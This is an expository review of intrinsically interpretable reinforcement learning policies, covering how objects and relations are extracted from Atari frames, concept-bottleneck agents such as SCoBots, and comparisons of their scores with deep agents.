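# Intrinsically interpretable reinforcement learning policies: logic, structured environments and features discovered from pixels

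## What makes a policy interpretable in itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. In Cart-Pole, a standard exercise, a pole is attached by a joint to a cart that moves along a track. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of its tip. The agent can push the cart left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the pole stays up.

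The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Most methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that the return from a given step is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy is the function that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

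For Cart-Pole a few conditions on the pole's angle and tip velocity can serve as a policy. For harder tasks, and especially when the state is a screen image, researchers usually make the policy a neural network and speak of a deep agent. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Its training builds on an older rule, Q-learning, which moves each estimate a small step α towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state s′:

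Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy network directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Both methods produce a large array of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why the agent moved left.

### Which model does the acting

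An intrinsically interpretable policy is one that people can read and that itself selects the actions. It might be a set of rules or a small decision tree, which tests one yes-or-no condition after another until it reaches an action. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, show such a tree for Cart-Pole and point out that its policy is visibly not left-right symmetric. Finding the same asymmetry in a neural network would require experiments. The asymmetry is not necessarily a fault, since many reasonable policies for the task have one.

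A separate method produces a post hoc explanation of a policy afterwards, while the original policy goes on acting. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes such a system by Krening and colleagues, in which a reinforcement learner chooses the actions and a second model turns the state into a sentence about strategy. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences can sound plausible without describing how the first model chose.

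Distillation is hard to place under these definitions. A trained network supplies examples of what to do in many states, and a simpler model, often a decision tree, learns to imitate them. VIPER, a method from 2018, produces trees this way, and the literature disagrees on how to classify it. Rudin and colleagues put it among post hoc approximations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and groups interpretable policies under one heading. Within that heading, the survey separates 54 works that learn a readable policy directly from 34, including VIPER, that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two terms, describing post hoc conversion as a way to produce an intrinsically interpretable policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues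 (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, count trees learned by imitation as interpretable policies.

Under the definitions above, the classification depends on which model acts after training. If the tree chooses the actions, it is an intrinsically interpretable policy, however it was produced. The same tree is a post hoc explanation if the network keeps acting and the tree only describes it.

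Whether a tree merely describes a network or replaces it as the acting policy matters because imitation is rarely exact. Suppose a tree agrees with its network in 95% of states. As a description, it misstates the agent's behaviour in the other 5%, and a reader cannot tell from the tree which states those are. If the tree is the acting policy, it describes the agent exactly, and any harm from the disagreement shows up in the agent's return, which is easy to measure. The harm may be considerable. If disagreements were independent, the tree and network would choose the same action for twenty steps in a row only about 36% of the time. Milani and colleagues add that an imitated policy is based only on the states its expert visited, so it may fail in new ones.

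Some authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" to mark the same distinction. For Kohler and colleagues, interpretability is intrinsic explainability. Rudin and colleagues treat interpretable machine learning and explainable AI as separate fields with separate histories. *NEWRON* (2021) cites a related distinction from a review by Arrieta and colleagues, in which interpretability is a passive feature of a model and explainability is an active one that covers anything done to clarify the model's inner workings. Usage varies, though. Lipton classes post hoc explanation as a kind of interpretability, and Saulières knowingly uses "explanation" for both. Rudin and colleagues complain that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

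### Simulatability

A policy written as a tree or a rule set is not necessarily readable. It must also be what Lipton calls simulatable, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He noted that this can refer to either the work needed to compute one output or the size of the whole model, and the two can differ greatly for decision trees. A full binary tree with twenty levels of tests needs only twenty answers to reach an action, which takes a minute or two by hand, but it has more than a million leaves, too many for a person to read in full.

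These two senses serve different purposes. Computing one action by hand is enough to find out why the paddle just moved down, but checking whether the agent would ever do something absurd requires a view of the whole policy.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not interpretable as a class. A deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Depth is a particular problem for distilled policies because, as Kohler and colleagues note, a tree often has to be deep to represent what a network does. How much time is "reasonable" remains a matter of judgement, though some researchers have tried to measure simulatability by how long a person needs to simulate the model.

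Besides size, interpretability depends on what Lipton called decomposability, which means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Anyone can compute the output of a tree with three tests, each on the brightness of a single pixel, but would learn almost nothing about the game from reading it. For this reason, Kohler and colleagues hold that readable policies for video games must be defined over objects instead of pixels.

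### The argument for readable models when the stakes are high

Explaining a network afterwards is often easier than replacing it, so requiring the model that acts to be readable itself needs a defence. The best-known defence is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, written with courts and hospitals in mind. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for anyone to understand.

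Her argument begins with faithfulness. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a user cannot tell whether to believe it in a particular case, and so has little reason to trust the black box it explains.

Two models can agree on outputs while relying on different features, so agreement on outputs would not be enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of what COMPAS does even if COMPAS never uses race.

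Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them.

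Rudin also thinks that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model often performs as well as an unreadable one when the data consist of meaningful features. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results let the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved performance significantly. She concludes that people should build interpretable models in the first place for high-stakes decisions.

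Rudin and colleagues later wrote that interpretability is probably unnecessary where little is at stake or where people can check each decision afterwards. They also said that a readable model doesn't automatically earn trust, since reading it may give people good reasons to distrust it.

The argument about faithfulness applies unchanged to reinforcement learning, but the one about accuracy is much less secure there. Its best evidence comes from tables in which every column already means something, whereas a deep agent usually receives raw pixels. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues listed interpretable reinforcement learning as the last of ten open challenges and wrote that, as far as they knew, no general and well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning existed.

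Rudin and colleagues gave several reasons why interpretable reinforcement learning is harder than ordinary interpretable prediction. The agent has to collect its own data by exploring, rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, and each action changes the states that follow. Readable policies existed for environments already described by relations, such as on(block1, block2) in a block-stacking task, but they were of limited practical use without a way to extract those relations from the domain. A 2018 method that wrote policies as short programs had the same limitation, and its programs performed slightly worse than the neural networks they imitated. Rudin and colleagues also left open the question of when a readable policy as good as the network exists.

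### The case for explaining trained networks

The other route is to keep a network that already works and interpret it after the fact, which Lipton notes doesn't sacrifice any of its performance. He worries that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match or surpass people on complex tasks. He also asks that anyone who gives up predictive power for transparency have a better reason than an institution's bias against new methods. People also explain their decisions after the fact. Nobody can read a doctor's brain, but doctors' post hoc explanations are still informative.

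Lipton also warns that a method tuned to produce explanations that satisfy people may produce misleading ones. Atrey and colleagues argued in 2020 that saliency maps in deep reinforcement learning are good for exploring what an agent might be doing but should not count as explanations of it. On this view, a post hoc method supplies hypotheses, which researchers then need to test on the agent.

Work on the inner mechanisms of trained networks has meanwhile become a large field, mostly concerned with language models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand those mechanisms fully, but complete accounts have proven difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's shift towards research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the company Goodfire, are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an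 Interpretable Basis*, they report that single neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

### From a Pong frame to a rule

Atari 2600 games, which date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, are the main test bed for interpretable policies that start from images. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard software for running them as the most-used evaluation framework for deep reinforcement learning. The games suit this work because the input is a real image, the score measures performance directly, and most screens show a modest number of objects that a person can name.

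Pong is among the simplest games. Two paddles face each other across the screen, a ball bounces between them, and a player scores when the opponent misses. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and can move it up or down or keep it still.

A single frame is a grid of 210 by 160 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 100,800 numbers. A deep agent typically receives a smaller, greyscale version of the last few frames, since one frame alone does not show which way the ball is moving. Its network maps these greyscale values directly to an action.

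A readable policy needs a shorter description. An object-centric state lists the things in the scene with their properties. For one frame, with positions made up for illustration and counted in pixels from the top left corner, the list might be:

| Object | Horizontal centre | Vertical centre | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99 | 122 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent's paddle | 142 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
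| Opponent's paddle | 18 | 118 | 4 | 16 |

Twelve numbers now describe the frame instead of 100,800, and each has a meaning. But the list does not yet include the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is what a player cares about. Subtracting the paddle's vertical centre from the ball's gives 122 − 100 = 22. Vertical positions increase downwards, so the ball is 22 pixels lower than the paddle. A predicate, which is a named property or relation of objects, can express this as below(ball, paddle). Someone has to decide how large the gap must be for the predicate to be true. A threshold of 4 pixels makes it true here and keeps the paddle from jittering when the ball is almost level. Many methods avoid a sharp threshold and let a predicate be true to some degree between 0 and 1.

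The last stage connects the relation to an action:

move down, if below(ball, paddle)

This becomes a complete policy for Pong when combined with a matching rule for moving up and no movement when neither condition holds. It is simulatable in both of Lipton's senses, since a person can compute any single action in seconds and read the whole policy at a glance. It may not be a strong policy, since it ignores the ball's direction, for instance. A better one might add the condition approaching(ball, paddle), which requires comparing the object lists of two successive frames.

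A reader can also see what the rule depends on. In this frame, the opponent's paddle, at 118, is also lower than the agent's paddle, so a rule that used the opponent's paddle instead of the ball would choose the same action. A reader can see the single term that differs between the written rules, but it could be very hard to tell apart two networks that differed in this way.

Reading the rule does not reveal errors in the object list. If the object detector mistakes a digit of the score display for the ball, the agent will follow the digit, and the rule will look as sensible as before. The detector is often itself a neural network. OCAtari extracts the object list for each game so that researchers can study object-centric policies without first training a detector, but an agent that has only the screen must still find the objects in the pixels.

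## Finding objects in raw images

Building an object list means locating each object, assigning it a type such as ball or paddle, and matching it with the same object in the previous frame. Methods differ widely, mainly in where the knowledge of what counts as an object comes from.

### Reading the game's memory

The easiest way to get a list of the objects in an Atari game is to read it from memory instead of the screen. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, the emulator exposes all of them, and some must hold the ball's coordinates. To build OCAtari, Delfosse and colleagues had to find out which bytes described which objects. They first wrote a colour-based extractor for each game, which works because most Atari objects have a few fixed colours. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score digits share a colour, but the extractor can tell them apart because only the paddle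 appears between the white boundary lines. Then people, random agents and trained DQN agents played the games while the extractor tracked the objects, and the researchers correlated the objects' positions with each byte of memory. They also changed individual bytes and watched what moved on the screen.

The bytes often need decoding. In Kangaroo, the memory stores the player's height as a category instead of a coordinate, and in Riverraid, OCAtari has to compute positions from anchor points on a grid. OCAtari outputs each object's type, position, size and colour, plus extras such as orientation in some games. The method needs no training or labelled data, but someone has to work out what the bytes mean for every game. It covered 44 games when the paper appeared, and it runs about 50 times faster than the colour-based extractor.

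Delfosse and colleagues compared the two extractors, counting an object as correct when both placed it within 5 pixels of the same point. They report an F-score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the method finds). The memory method averaged 94% on seven games. In some of the remaining disagreements, the memory method does better. For example, it keeps the blinking ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man on its list while they are invisible. This helps with tracking, but also gives the agent information that is not in the current frame.

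The list omits scenery, because OCAtari counts only small things that the agent can interact with as objects, and the console's memory contains no description of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. A Pong agent can learn from experience where the walls are, but an object list alone gives a Ms. Pac-Man agent the ghosts' positions without showing whether a wall stands between it and them. The method also works only for games, since a robot's camera has no memory that already stores the positions of objects.

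### Detectors trained on labelled images

A supervised detector learns from images in which someone has labeled the objects. Given a new image, it outputs a set of boxes or regions, each with a type taken from those labels.

Labels can be easy to produce for simple games. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Cardone, Ghisolfo and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net to find objects in Pong and in Arkanoid, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. A U-Net is a network that shrinks an image to capture its overall content, then expands it again and assigns a class to every pixel. The team's own program drew the training frames, so the pixels of each object could be labeled automatically. The network still missed objects sometimes, and the team corrected its output using the known shapes of the game's objects. Such a detector has no class for an object that its labels left out, and it may do badly on images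 that look different from its training frames.

General segmentation models remove much of the need for labels from the game itself. SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, takes an image or video and a prompt, such as a click on an object, then outlines the object and can track it through the video. People supplied or corrected a very large number of outlines for its training, but users don't have to retrain it for each new scene. It can lose an object that stays hidden for long or confuse it with a similar one nearby. It also doesn't name the objects it outlines, so someone still has to identify the ball in Pong as a ball.

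### Decomposing scenes without labels

SPACE, a neural network from 2020, learns from unlabelled frames to find objects. It is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small set of numbers and is trained to rebuild the image from them as closely as possible. SPACE encodes the background separately and divides the frame into a grid. For each cell, it estimates whether an object is present, where its bounding box lies and what it looks like, with the appearance described by a vector of numbers. These constraints are meant to make it easiest to rebuild the frame object by object.

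Slot attention, also from 2020, starts with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, instead of a grid, and uses attention weights to divide the pixels among them. The weights for each part of the image sum to one across the slots, so a slot that takes most of a region leaves little of it for the others. After a few rounds, each slot should describe one object, and its attention weights show where the object is. The model is again trained only to reconstruct the image.

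*Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested SPACE and slot attention on eight Atari games, and neither worked well. SPACE had an average F-score of 38%. Slot attention scored 4% on a different measure, the adjusted Rand index, on which a random grouping of pixels scores about 0% and a perfect one 100%. SPACE may have done better because of its grid and its built-in assumption about object size. Even Pong, with three moving objects, was too hard. This is probably partly because the networks are trained to reconstruct the frame, and missing a small object barely increases the reconstruction error. A ball of 8 pixels, for example, makes up about 0.02% of the frame.

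Even when SPACE found the objects, as in Space Invaders, a simple classifier still had trouble using the appearance vectors to tell their types apart. Training had not required objects of the same type to have similar vectors.

To correct both errors, Delfosse and colleagues added two facts about the physical world to the training: objects tend to move, and they do not vanish from one frame to the next. A motion-estimation step first marks the moving pixels in each frame. For these games, comparing the frame with a picture of the empty background is enough. One extra loss term then pushes the network's estimated locations towards the marked regions. The other works on the appearance vectors of objects in successive frames:

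continuity loss = Σ λ · similarity(object i at time t, object j at time t + 1)

The sum runs over all pairs of detected objects. The weight λ is negative (−β) when j is both the nearest object to i and the most similar to it, and 1 for every other pair. Training minimizes the sum, which pulls together the vectors of what is probably the same object and pushes all others apart. Two identical space invaders count as different objects, so the term makes it slightly harder to sort objects by type.

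Classification improved anyway. With a single labelled example of each type, a classifier using the new SPACE vectors was right 65% of the time on average, 3.5 times as often as with the old ones. Average detection scores rose from 38% to 85% for SPACE and from 4% to 95% for slot attention. The later OCAtari paper compared F-scores on seven games, taking the colour-based extractor as correct:

| Game | SPACE | SPACE with motion training | Game memory |
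|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Carnival | 48.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Riverraid | 45.0 | 76.6 | 95.7 |
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |

Motion training needs video in which the important things move, and it is biased against objects that stay still. Richer scenes would also need a better way to estimate motion than comparison with a fixed background.

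A score of 87% on Pong was not high enough for agents to play well. Delfosse and colleagues took agents that had learned Pong with perfect positions and, without further training, gave them detected positions instead. With perfect positions, the agents won by an average of 20 points out of a possible 21. With plain SPACE they lost by 21, and with motion training they lost by 11. The best single agent won by 4.8. In Boxing, the average fell from 36 to 8.4. The Pong agents had never trained with a missing ball, so agents that learned with the imperfect detector from the start might do better. Delfosse and colleagues also suggest using the game's reward to improve the detector itself, an idea pursued in later work on learning features and policies together.

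### A highlighted region is not a named feature

Related methods look for the parts of the image that matter for the task. In *An Attentive Approach for Building Partial Reasoning Agents from Pixels*, Alver and Precup (2024) built agents that plan with a learned simulator of the environment. Each agent separates its surroundings into distinct aspects, selects the relevant ones, and passes only those to the simulator. This helped the agents generalise, and a person can inspect which aspects an agent selected at a given moment.

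Other methods take a trained agent and mask all of the image except the regions that seem to drive the agent's behaviour. These masks are much like the saliency maps that Rudin criticised. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a network to make such masks, using the agent's own actions instead of human labels as the training signal. If the agent would act the same way with most of the image hidden, the visible part presumably contains the evidence for the action.

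*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) matches rewards instead of actions. One part of a network extracts features from the image, another turns them into a mask, and the network is trained to make the masked image lead to the same reward as the full one. This is harder than matching actions because the reward comes from the environment, and ordinary supervised training cannot backpropagate through it. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a separate network to search sequences of observations for features that are relevant to the agent's decisions over a longer period.

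Like saliency maps, all of these methods show *where* the relevant information is but not *what* it is. A mask for Pong that highlights the ball and both paddles looks the same whether the agent uses the ball's height, its direction, or the height of the opponent's paddle. To get from the mask to below(ball, paddle), someone has to identify the region as a ball, measure its position, and establish that the position is what matters. Methods that this literature calls "causal" don't supply this information either. *Leveraging Reward Consistency* models causes with a neural network because an explicit graph of causes and effects is usually unavailable. A mask can still help narrow down which parts of the screen are worth naming.

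### Perfect objects in the comparisons

Many published results for readable policies rely on near-perfect object information read from memory, while the deep agents in the same comparison receive only pixels. This difference is the main caveat to the readable policies' scores.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoBots, or successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model base its decisions only on named concepts. SCoBots take a list of objects and compute relations between them, such as distances, and a decision tree then chooses the action. They scored at least as well as deep agents on all nine Atari games in the study. But SCoBots got their objects from OCAtari, while the deep agents got four black-and-white frames. The paper lists this "quasi-perfect"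 object extraction among its limitations.

Whether an agent receives objects or pixels could greatly affect its score. In the OCAtari paper, an ordinary PPO network that received object coordinates from the last two frames did at least as well as a pixel-based one on eight games. That network was no more readable than the pixel-based one, so the object list alone can account for good scores. *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (2024) gives a starker example, a task in which the agent must move boxes to the right if a heart is present and ellipses to the left otherwise. PPO and another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, could not learn this rule from pixels, even with a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. So when a readable policy given perfect objects ties with a deep agent that sees pixels, the result is weak evidence about how much readability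 reduces performance. A neural network given the same object list would be a better comparison.

To test whether SCoBots need perfect object detection, Delfosse and colleagues added errors to the agents' input. They gave each object a 5% chance of going undetected and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to its horizontal and vertical position. They based these values on the earlier results with motion-trained SPACE. Agents that learned from this noisy input did about as well as those with clean input on eight of the nine games and noticeably worse on Kangaroo.

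This is encouraging, but the test used the neural versions of the agents, before their conversion into decision trees. A tree compares a measurement with a sharp threshold. If an object is 2 pixels past the threshold, noise of this size puts it on the wrong side about a quarter of the time, and it is unclear how much this would hurt the trees' performance. Random noise is also easier to handle than a real detector's errors. At a 5% miss rate, independent misses would hide the ball in two successive frames only once in 400 cases, while a real detector may miss the ball every time it reaches a certain part of the screen.

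### From pixels to distilled rules

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built the first version of SCoBots to run from pixels to rules, in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. They trained the parts one after another. SPACE with motion training learned to find objects using 2,048 four-frame sequences collected by a random agent. A clustering algorithm sorted the objects' appearance vectors into types, and a simple tracker matched each object to the nearest one in the previous frame. A network trained with PPO then learned to play from relations between the detected objects. Finally, ECLAIRE distilled the network into IF-THEN rules, using 50,000 examples of its behaviour.

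The system needs almost no labels, but OCAtari supplied the number of object types and a small set of named examples for giving clusters names such as "ball". Grandien and colleagues also discarded detections outside the areas where moving objects can appear, and some versions used only relations that a person had judged relevant to the game.

Grandien and colleagues tested detection on Pong, Boxing and Skiing. The detector was most accurate in Boxing and slightly less accurate in Pong, where it often missed the ball. In Skiing it got only about four in five objects right and classified many trees as the player. The researchers did not train agents for Skiing, mainly because its rewards arrive so late that even deep agents struggle with it.

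The scores below are for the best configurations with detected objects and rules in the other two games. They are listed with the scores of the same configurations using other inputs or a neural policy. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Objects from | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
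| Pixels | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Pixels | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| No object list | Deep agent on images | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| – | Human reference | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| – | Random play | −20.7 | 0.1 |

In Pong, the fully readable chain comes within 2 points of the deep agent and beats the human reference. In Boxing, it falls far short of the deep agent, mostly because of the detector. Extracting objects from pixels instead of reading them from memory lowers the neural policy's score by 28 points, while turning the network into rules lowers the score by less than 2 points when the object information is perfect. Yet Boxing had the best detection score of any game. That score counts an object as found when its estimated centre is close enough to the true one, so a high score is possible despite small position errors, which may matter when the boxers are exchanging punches. The tracker may also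 contribute, since it can mix up objects that overlap for several frames.

The Pong result is also fragile. Three other configurations with detected objects and rules had losing scores of −7.6, −3.2 and −3.8. Each figure comes from a single training run and five test games. When the detector misses an object, the system sets every relation involving that object to zero, which looks risky for any readable policy. A rule that uses the vertical distance between ball and paddle then gets the same value for a missing ball as for one exactly level with the paddle.

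A more basic problem is that the rule set ECLAIRE produced is hard to interpret, as Grandien and colleagues acknowledge. It has many rules with long conditions, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same frame, in which case the agent follows the one with the highest confidence. Although the agent's policy is written as rules, it is not very readable by Lipton's standard of simulatability.

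### Symbols and rules from video

Cardone and colleagues use symbolic methods for more of the perception process. Their U-Net turns each frame into patches, and a symbolic module joins patches from successive frames into lasting objects. The module uses principles that developmental psychologists attribute to infants, such as that objects persist and move continuously. When the evidence is ambiguous, it keeps several interpretations in parallel, scores them for simplicity and for how much of the observed motion they explain, and drops those that score poorly after a grace period.

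The module then looks for regular changes and writes them down as rules. For the ball in Pong, it found

contact with the bottom → new vertical speed = −1 × old vertical speed

The module grouped objects with similar behaviour into classes, which in Pong were the walls, the ball and the paddles. Ghisolfo (2026), in *Design and Development of a Framework for Extracting Interpretable Symbolic Knowledge*, the master's thesis behind the work, emphasises that the module starts from anonymous patches without predefined categories. This is true of the module, but the patches come from a network that had labels for balls, paddles and bricks. The module also needs the right variables as input. Without a record of the player's key presses, it found no rule for how the paddles move.

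A DQN chose actions from object properties such as position and velocity. It received no game score and was rewarded for changing what happened to other objects, compared with what the learned rules predicted if it did nothing, plus bonuses in some versions. Two of these versions won 99% and 100% of Arkanoid games, and performance stayed nearly perfect without retraining when the ball became five times larger. Learning took about 2,500 episodes, compared with about 100 for a DQN trained on pixels with the game score. In Pong, the agent's average survival time rose from 1.2 to 13.3 seconds over more than 5,000 episodes.

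Cardone and colleagues extract rules that describe how the game works. A reader can learn from these rules why the ball bounced, but not why the paddle moved left, because the DQN still chooses the agent's actions. Their system therefore has readable inputs and a readable model of the environment, but its policy is not intrinsically interpretable.

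## Building relations and concepts from objects

An object list contains named quantities, but the ones that decide an action often have to be computed from them. Most work on this step builds on the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. The model reaches its answer in two steps:

input x → concepts c = g(x) → output y = f(c)

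For a bird, c might include the colour of the wings, and y would be the species. Because f receives only c, a person can correct a wrong concept value and see how the answer changes, which researchers call an intervention.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) describes three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, f learns from the concept values that g predicts. In joint training, g and f learn together, so errors in the final answer also change how g computes the concepts.

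A reinforcement learning policy can have the same structure, π(s) = f(g(s)), with an action as its output. But the concepts in image classification mostly describe single objects, and control tasks also need relations. In Pong, for example, the right move depends on the ball's height relative to the paddle, which involves two objects, and on the ball's direction, which can't be determined from a single frame.

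### How SCoBots choose an action

The SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues have one bottleneck for objects and another for relations. Their policy is a chain of three functions:

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s), F))

The object extractor ω turns recent frames into a list of objects with their properties. The relation extractor μ applies a fixed set F of formulas to those objects and collects the results in a vector. The action selector ρ maps the vector to an action. F includes the distance between two objects along each axis, straight-line distance, speed, velocity, the midpoint between two objects, a colour name, and a "planned intersection", which projects one object onto another's path. μ can also pass object properties through unchanged.

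In the Pong frame described earlier, the ball's centre was at (99, 122) and the agent's paddle at (142, 100). Suppose that one frame before, the ball was at (95, 119) and the paddle at (142, 98). With the functions that Delfosse and colleagues kept for Pong, the vector has 14 numbers:

| Concept | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's position | from the list | 99, 122 |
| Ball's previous position | from the list | 95, 119 |
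| Paddle's position | from the list | 142, 100 |
| Paddle's previous position | from the list | 142, 98 |
| Distance from paddle to ball | 99 − 142, 122 − 100 | −43, 22 |
| Ball's velocity | 99 − 95, 122 − 119 | 4, 3 |
| Paddle's velocity | 142 − 142, 100 − 98 | 0, 2 |

The condition below(ball, paddle) is now a test on a single entry, the vertical distance of 22.

Delfosse and colleagues train ρ with PPO as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, because networks are easy to optimise by gradient descent. They then use VIPER to distil it into a decision tree, which selects the actions. They train the object extractor separately from the action selector, which makes each learning problem simpler.

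### Scores on nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine games for 20 million frames each, with three random seeds. For the "guided" agents, a person removed concepts that seemed irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards. The last column covers deep agents trained on an older version of the game software.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep agent | Deep agent, older version |
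|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 51.4 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

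The SCoBots paper concludes that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on every game and better on five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. This is roughly right for the better of the two SCoBot versions, though the guided Boxing agent is clearly worse than the deep agent.

SCoBots may have beaten the deep agents in Asterix and Kangaroo largely because the deep agents in the main comparison were weak. That comparison used newer software that repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes the games harder. It also left out reward clipping, a common way to stabilise learning. Deep agents trained on the older version with clipped rewards scored far higher in both games than any SCoBot did. No SCoBot ran under the older settings, so it is unclear which kind of agent would have scored higher there.

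Guidance helped most in Skiing, where the large reward for passing between flags arrives only at the end of the run. The deep and unguided agents did worse than random play, which scores −17,098. Since the concepts are numbers with known meanings, a person can build an extra reward out of them:

extra reward = Σ α · (value of concept)

Each concept has a weight α, which is positive if the concept should be encouraged and negative if it should be discouraged. Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the skier for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this and brought the score fairly close to the human reference of −4,336.

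In Kangaroo, a reward for progress towards the captive joey raised the score and got the agent to complete the level. In Pong, inspection of the tree exposed a shortcut, and removing the opponent's paddle from the object list corrected it with almost no change in score. The guided agents also did better in Seaquest and probably in Bowling, but worse in Boxing and Tennis.

Pruning also saves computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. Training took about 7.5 hours on average for guided SCoBots and 12.5 for unguided ones. In Seaquest, guided SCoBots took 9 hours and unguided ones took 25.

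### What happens without relations

To test how much the relations matter, Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only object properties. The neural agents got noticeably worse on one of nine games, Seaquest, while the tree versions got worse on six.

Relations add no information, since they all follow from the objects' properties. A network can recompute a distance in its first layer, where each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs. An ordinary decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so to test whether the ball is lower than the paddle, it has to split the paddle's range into bands and use a different ball threshold in each. The paddle in Pong moves over about 156 pixels, so with bands of 4 pixels the tree would need 39 thresholds to approximate a single exact test on the vertical distance. A tree of that size is also much harder to read.

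The Seaquest result is hard to interpret. The guided agent scored more than twice as much as the unguided one, yet it kept no relations, according to the paper's list of pruned features.

### Choosing concepts from a longer list

People wrote the functions in F and decided which to keep for each game. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the selection. Their method starts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the paddle's height is above 0", and picks k of them. They consider a concept worth keeping if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

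The method needs estimates of the expected returns Q(s, a) under an existing policy. The difference between two states s and s′ is then

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

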